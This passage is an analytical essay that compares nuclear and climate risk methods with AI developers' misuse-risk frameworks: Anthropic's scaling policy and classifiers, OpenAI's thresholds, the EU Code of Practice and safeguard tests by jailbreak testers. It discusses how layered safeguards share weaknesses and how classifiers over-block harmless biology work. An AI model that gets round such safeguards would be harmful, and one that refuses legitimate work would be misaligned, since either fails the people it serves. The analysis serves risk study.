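The figure of $5,200 per rem depends on the linear model. The NRC derived it in 2022 by multiplying about $9 million, the value it puts on preventing a death, by a risk of 0.00058 deaths per rem. Avoiding a small dose would be worth more than that per rem if the curve were supralinear, and nothing if there were a safe threshold and the dose fell below it.

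The proposal divided people who accept the model. In a comment posted by McGuire, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported keeping the model but had concerns about other parts of the rule. The American Nuclear Society had earlier complained that operators minimised doses when they should have balanced costs and benefits, while the Union of Concerned Scientists saw no technical basis for changing either the model or ALARA. In late July, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the NRC expected to finalise the proposed rule within months.

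The NRC kept its default model but proposed a different rule for acting on it, so choosing a model did not settle how cautious to be. AI regulators could not yet even choose a default model of misuse, because specialists have not agreed on a standard one, and a test score measures exposure to danger much less directly than a radiation dose does.

### Several barriers

Reactor designers also use defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on one. The fuel's metal cladding, the sealed cooling system and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. Other layers include preventing faults, detecting them early, cooling the core after an accident and, as a last resort, evacuating the area.

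This approach reduces the need to know how an accident will start. A containment building can hold radioactive material whether the core melted because a pipe broke or because the pumps lost power. But the barriers must fail independently. If each of three independent barriers fails one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If some event with a chance of one in 1,000 disables all of them, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000.

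At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The steam explosion in the earlier dispute was alarming for a similar reason. It could have broken both the vessel and the containment almost at once.

Anthropic's (2026) online history of its safety policy includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls adjust safeguards to the user. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers in real time, and slower monitoring looks for anything they missed. Staff respond to newly discovered ways of getting round the model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks.

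These layers can share weaknesses. In the plan, monitoring supplies data for updating the classifiers, so that data would lack any method the monitoring misses. A layer can also be absent without outsiders knowing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. That does not mean any contractor did something dangerous, but a risk estimate that counted the classifiers as a barrier would have been wrong for that traffic.

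All four layers also protect the same route, through Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. An attacker who switches to another developer's system avoids all four layers. Screening orders of synthetic DNA is a more independent barrier because it works at a later step, whichever model the attacker used, but it doesn't stop attacks that need no DNA order.

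### Whether the dispute changes the decision

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, describes how to make a decision without resolving every dispute. Analysts first list the assumptions they made where specialists have no agreed modelling approach. They then repeat the calculation under reasonable alternatives and compare each result with the level of risk the regulator accepts. A disputed assumption is "key" only if changing it could change the decision.

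For example, the NRC treats a change to a plant as very small if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million a year. Suppose an operator wants to test a pump less often. One model predicts an increase of 0.3 in a million a year and another predicts 0.8. The predictions differ by a factor of nearly three, but the change is very small under both. If a third defensible model predicted 4 in a million, whether the change counted as very small would depend on the model. The operator could then improve the analysis, ask for a smaller change, add another protective measure or monitor the pump more closely.

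The same test works on the counterfeiting models without weighting them. The three models predicted 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 successes a year with the AI system. An authority willing to accept 0.1 could ignore the dispute, but one willing to accept only 0.03 would have to find out whether easier engraving attracts more forgers. The Ebola models were reassuring in a similar way, because the same interventions looked good across models even though estimates of the outbreak's size differed.

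The test depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. Under NUREG-1855, a reasonable alternative must be broadly accepted among specialists and have a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it challenges. This spares analysts from answering every speculation, but it might also keep a correct but unpopular theory out of the calculation.

A more basic difficulty for AI developers is that the test requires a limit on risk, such as a maximum number of core melts a year, but most AI thresholds describe what a model can do. Two analysts could agree that a model has crossed such a threshold and still disagree about how much harm will follow. Rerunning the threshold test would not reveal this disagreement, because the test doesn't include either analyst's theory of harm.

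### Confidence, likelihood and storylines

The IPCC asks its authors to rate their confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an outcome. They rate confidence on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Likelihood terms refer to probabilities, so "very likely" means at least 90%.

The IPCC's 2021 sea level projections show why it needs separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Under very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It also said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, but it had low confidence in this projection because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse. With a single probability range, the IPCC would have had to leave out this possibility or present it as better understood than it was.

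In the counterfeiting example, an analyst could be highly confident that the AI system doubles success at engraving, because the trial supports that claim. The analyst could still have low confidence that the system doubles the number of forgeries, since that depends on which causal structure is right.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes close to this format. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and called the latter "an inherently uncertain threat model". These qualifiers are useful, but the rating does not separate thin evidence from disagreement among experts, which the IPCC's guidance does.

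In 2018 Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described storylines, another option for cases where probabilities would give false precision. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. For instance, future rainfall around the Mediterranean depends partly on how much the upper atmosphere over the tropics warms and how the winds around the Arctic change. Climate scientists can describe a separate future for each combination, and a water company can then check whether its reservoirs would cope with the driest of these futures.

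Shepherd and colleagues argue that people grasp particular events more easily than probabilities, and that planners can work backwards from a weak point in their own system to what might cause trouble. Storylines also keep rival mechanisms separate, whereas averaging would blend them.

A storyline cannot show how much money to spend on preventing the events it describes, though, because that depends on their probability. The method also transfers imperfectly to misuse, because physics rules out many combinations of winds and temperatures, while much less limits how motives, skills and suppliers can combine. Arnold and Mauroni complain that analysts of hypothetical AI attacks move too easily from possible to plausible, and their complaint applies strongly here.

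### The pathways behind AI thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

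The safeguards targeted long, connected sequences of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and jailbreaks that would reliably unlock such help. They did not aim to block single facts that anyone could easily find. This makes sense if attackers are held back by a lack of sustained guidance rather than by a missing fact, so the design favored one theory of misuse over others.

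Anthropic also relied on its assumptions about attackers when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard that month. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. If the main danger were instead one well-funded team, a single theft could matter a great deal.

The original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that one company's pause might leave the least careful developers in the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, calls for a "strong argument"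 that risk is contained and no longer prescribes a list of controls for each future level of ability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 puts a model in its "High" category for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making a known threat. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the agent could give such assistance.

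| Threshold | Who is assumed to attempt the harm | What AI is assumed to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
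| OpenAI, High, biology | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Experts, or an AI system connected to laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process without human help |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Attackers of no specified skill | Automation that removes limits on the scale of attacks |

The thresholds for novices are based on the assumption that many people have the motive and could obtain what they need, so technical help determines whether they succeed. These thresholds would give little warning of a model that was useless to novices but saved a trained team a year. Anthropic's second threshold is meant to cover such teams. It is based on an assumption also found in the company's system cards, that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons.

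OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, but they don't show how much risk one more release would add.

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it can automate both finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Finding flaws alone is not enough, which fits the records from early 2026, when discoveries rose much faster than exploitation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold in its main table. The two documents show that the companies disagree about which pathways need a threshold, but they don't show how much risk either company expects from cyber attacks.

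According to Webull, an investment platform, by August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the first of its two weapons thresholds, but did not consider the second crossed. In its policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Outsiders therefore know which kind of attacker each threshold concerns, but cannot predict what test result would count as crossing it.

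### Scenarios and safeguard tests

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Those who sign it must develop scenarios describing the path to harm for each large-scale risk they identify, then build risk models on those scenarios. They must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, as a number, a range or a category such as "moderate". Before releasing a model, they must decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessment and safeguards.

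Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed from its own framework.

These duties make it harder for a developer to rely on a test score alone, but they still let the developer choose which causal paths to consider. The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. A developer could carefully model ten scenarios that all assume attackers lack information. The safety margin might then be large enough to cover errors in the numbers but too small to cover a mistake about the mechanism.

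The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has worked out how tests of safeguards could feed into such a model. AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerns an imaginary developer:

1. Testers try to get round the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. They can test each safeguard separately and combine the results.
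2. The developer enters those results in an "uplift model", along with evidence about the AI system's abilities and likely attackers. The model estimates how far the extra effort would deter real misuse.
3. After release, continued testing or rewards for reporting jailbreaks show whether the safeguards are getting easier to defeat. If the estimated risk rises too far, the developer strengthens them or restricts the system.

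Unlike a list of blocked requests, this connects a technical measurement to a decision. But the tests directly inform only part of the calculation. Suppose testers need three weeks to get around a safeguard. The developer must still estimate how many attackers would give up before then, how many would use a different model, and how many never needed AI. Those estimates depend on theories of motive and opportunity that analysts dispute.

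The final step is useful because it gives a developer who has underestimated how quickly attackers will adapt another chance to notice. But the signal comes from people testing the safeguards, so the developer would learn little about an attacker who was stopped by something else, or who succeeded without anyone connecting the harm to the AI system.

### Acting early

The main argument for acting before the dispute is settled is that safeguards take time to build. In the essay for METR, Righetti says that classifiers for dangerous weapons information probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started building safeguards only after a trial found serious uplift would have to either release the model without tested safeguards or delay it. Righetti distinguishes the date when a company should start building safeguards from the later date when they must work reliably. Starting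 early leaves time to find weaknesses and make the safeguards block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic followed roughly this course. In October 2024, it wrote that its teams were already building the stronger safeguards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it later decided to introduce them in anticipation of its next models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

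The reasonable level of caution also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. Righetti argues that running a somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards once a trial's results are available. That reasoning fails for a model anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

Early action burdens people with no harmful purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users describe sessions that stopped in the middle of harmless work.

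In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results became much easier to ask. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that this still made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Helpful and harmful work overlap in ways that are hard to avoid. Making a live vaccine means growing the organism that causes the disease, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

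Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose one biology request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. In a million requests, it will block about 10,000 harmless ones and probably the single dangerous one. This could still be worthwhile if the dangerous request might lead to a catastrophe, but not if the person who sent it had no way of getting the materials. The value of the safeguard therefore depends on the disputed pathway.

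Companies can make restrictions less of a hindrance to legitimate research by giving approved researchers wider access. Anthropic runs such a programme for life scientists. However, all five cases of possible biological misuse it reported in September 2026 involved working scientists, so a professional position is not enough to show that someone's work is safe.

Critics of precaution can also object that events never prove these thresholds wrong. If no attack happens, a company can credit its safeguards and a sceptic can say there was never going to be one, and the absence of an attack is consistent with both explanations. The standard "we cannot rule it out" also becomes easier to meet as tests become too easy for the models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out a separate threshold, for automated AI research, was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective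 judgement than it wanted.

In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was a condition for reversing the decision, but not a numerical one. In the Active Site trial, AI from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the trial in 2026, Anthropic had more capable models, and under its current policy it promises to maintain or improve the protections. Keeping them was reasonable, since the trial had tested older models on one pathway. But the episode illustrates the critics' point, because a trial takes longer than developing the next model, so its result can always be out of date.

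Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August because it had a more precise classifier. It had no new evidence about what stops attackers, and it still judged that Fable 5 could help them significantly.
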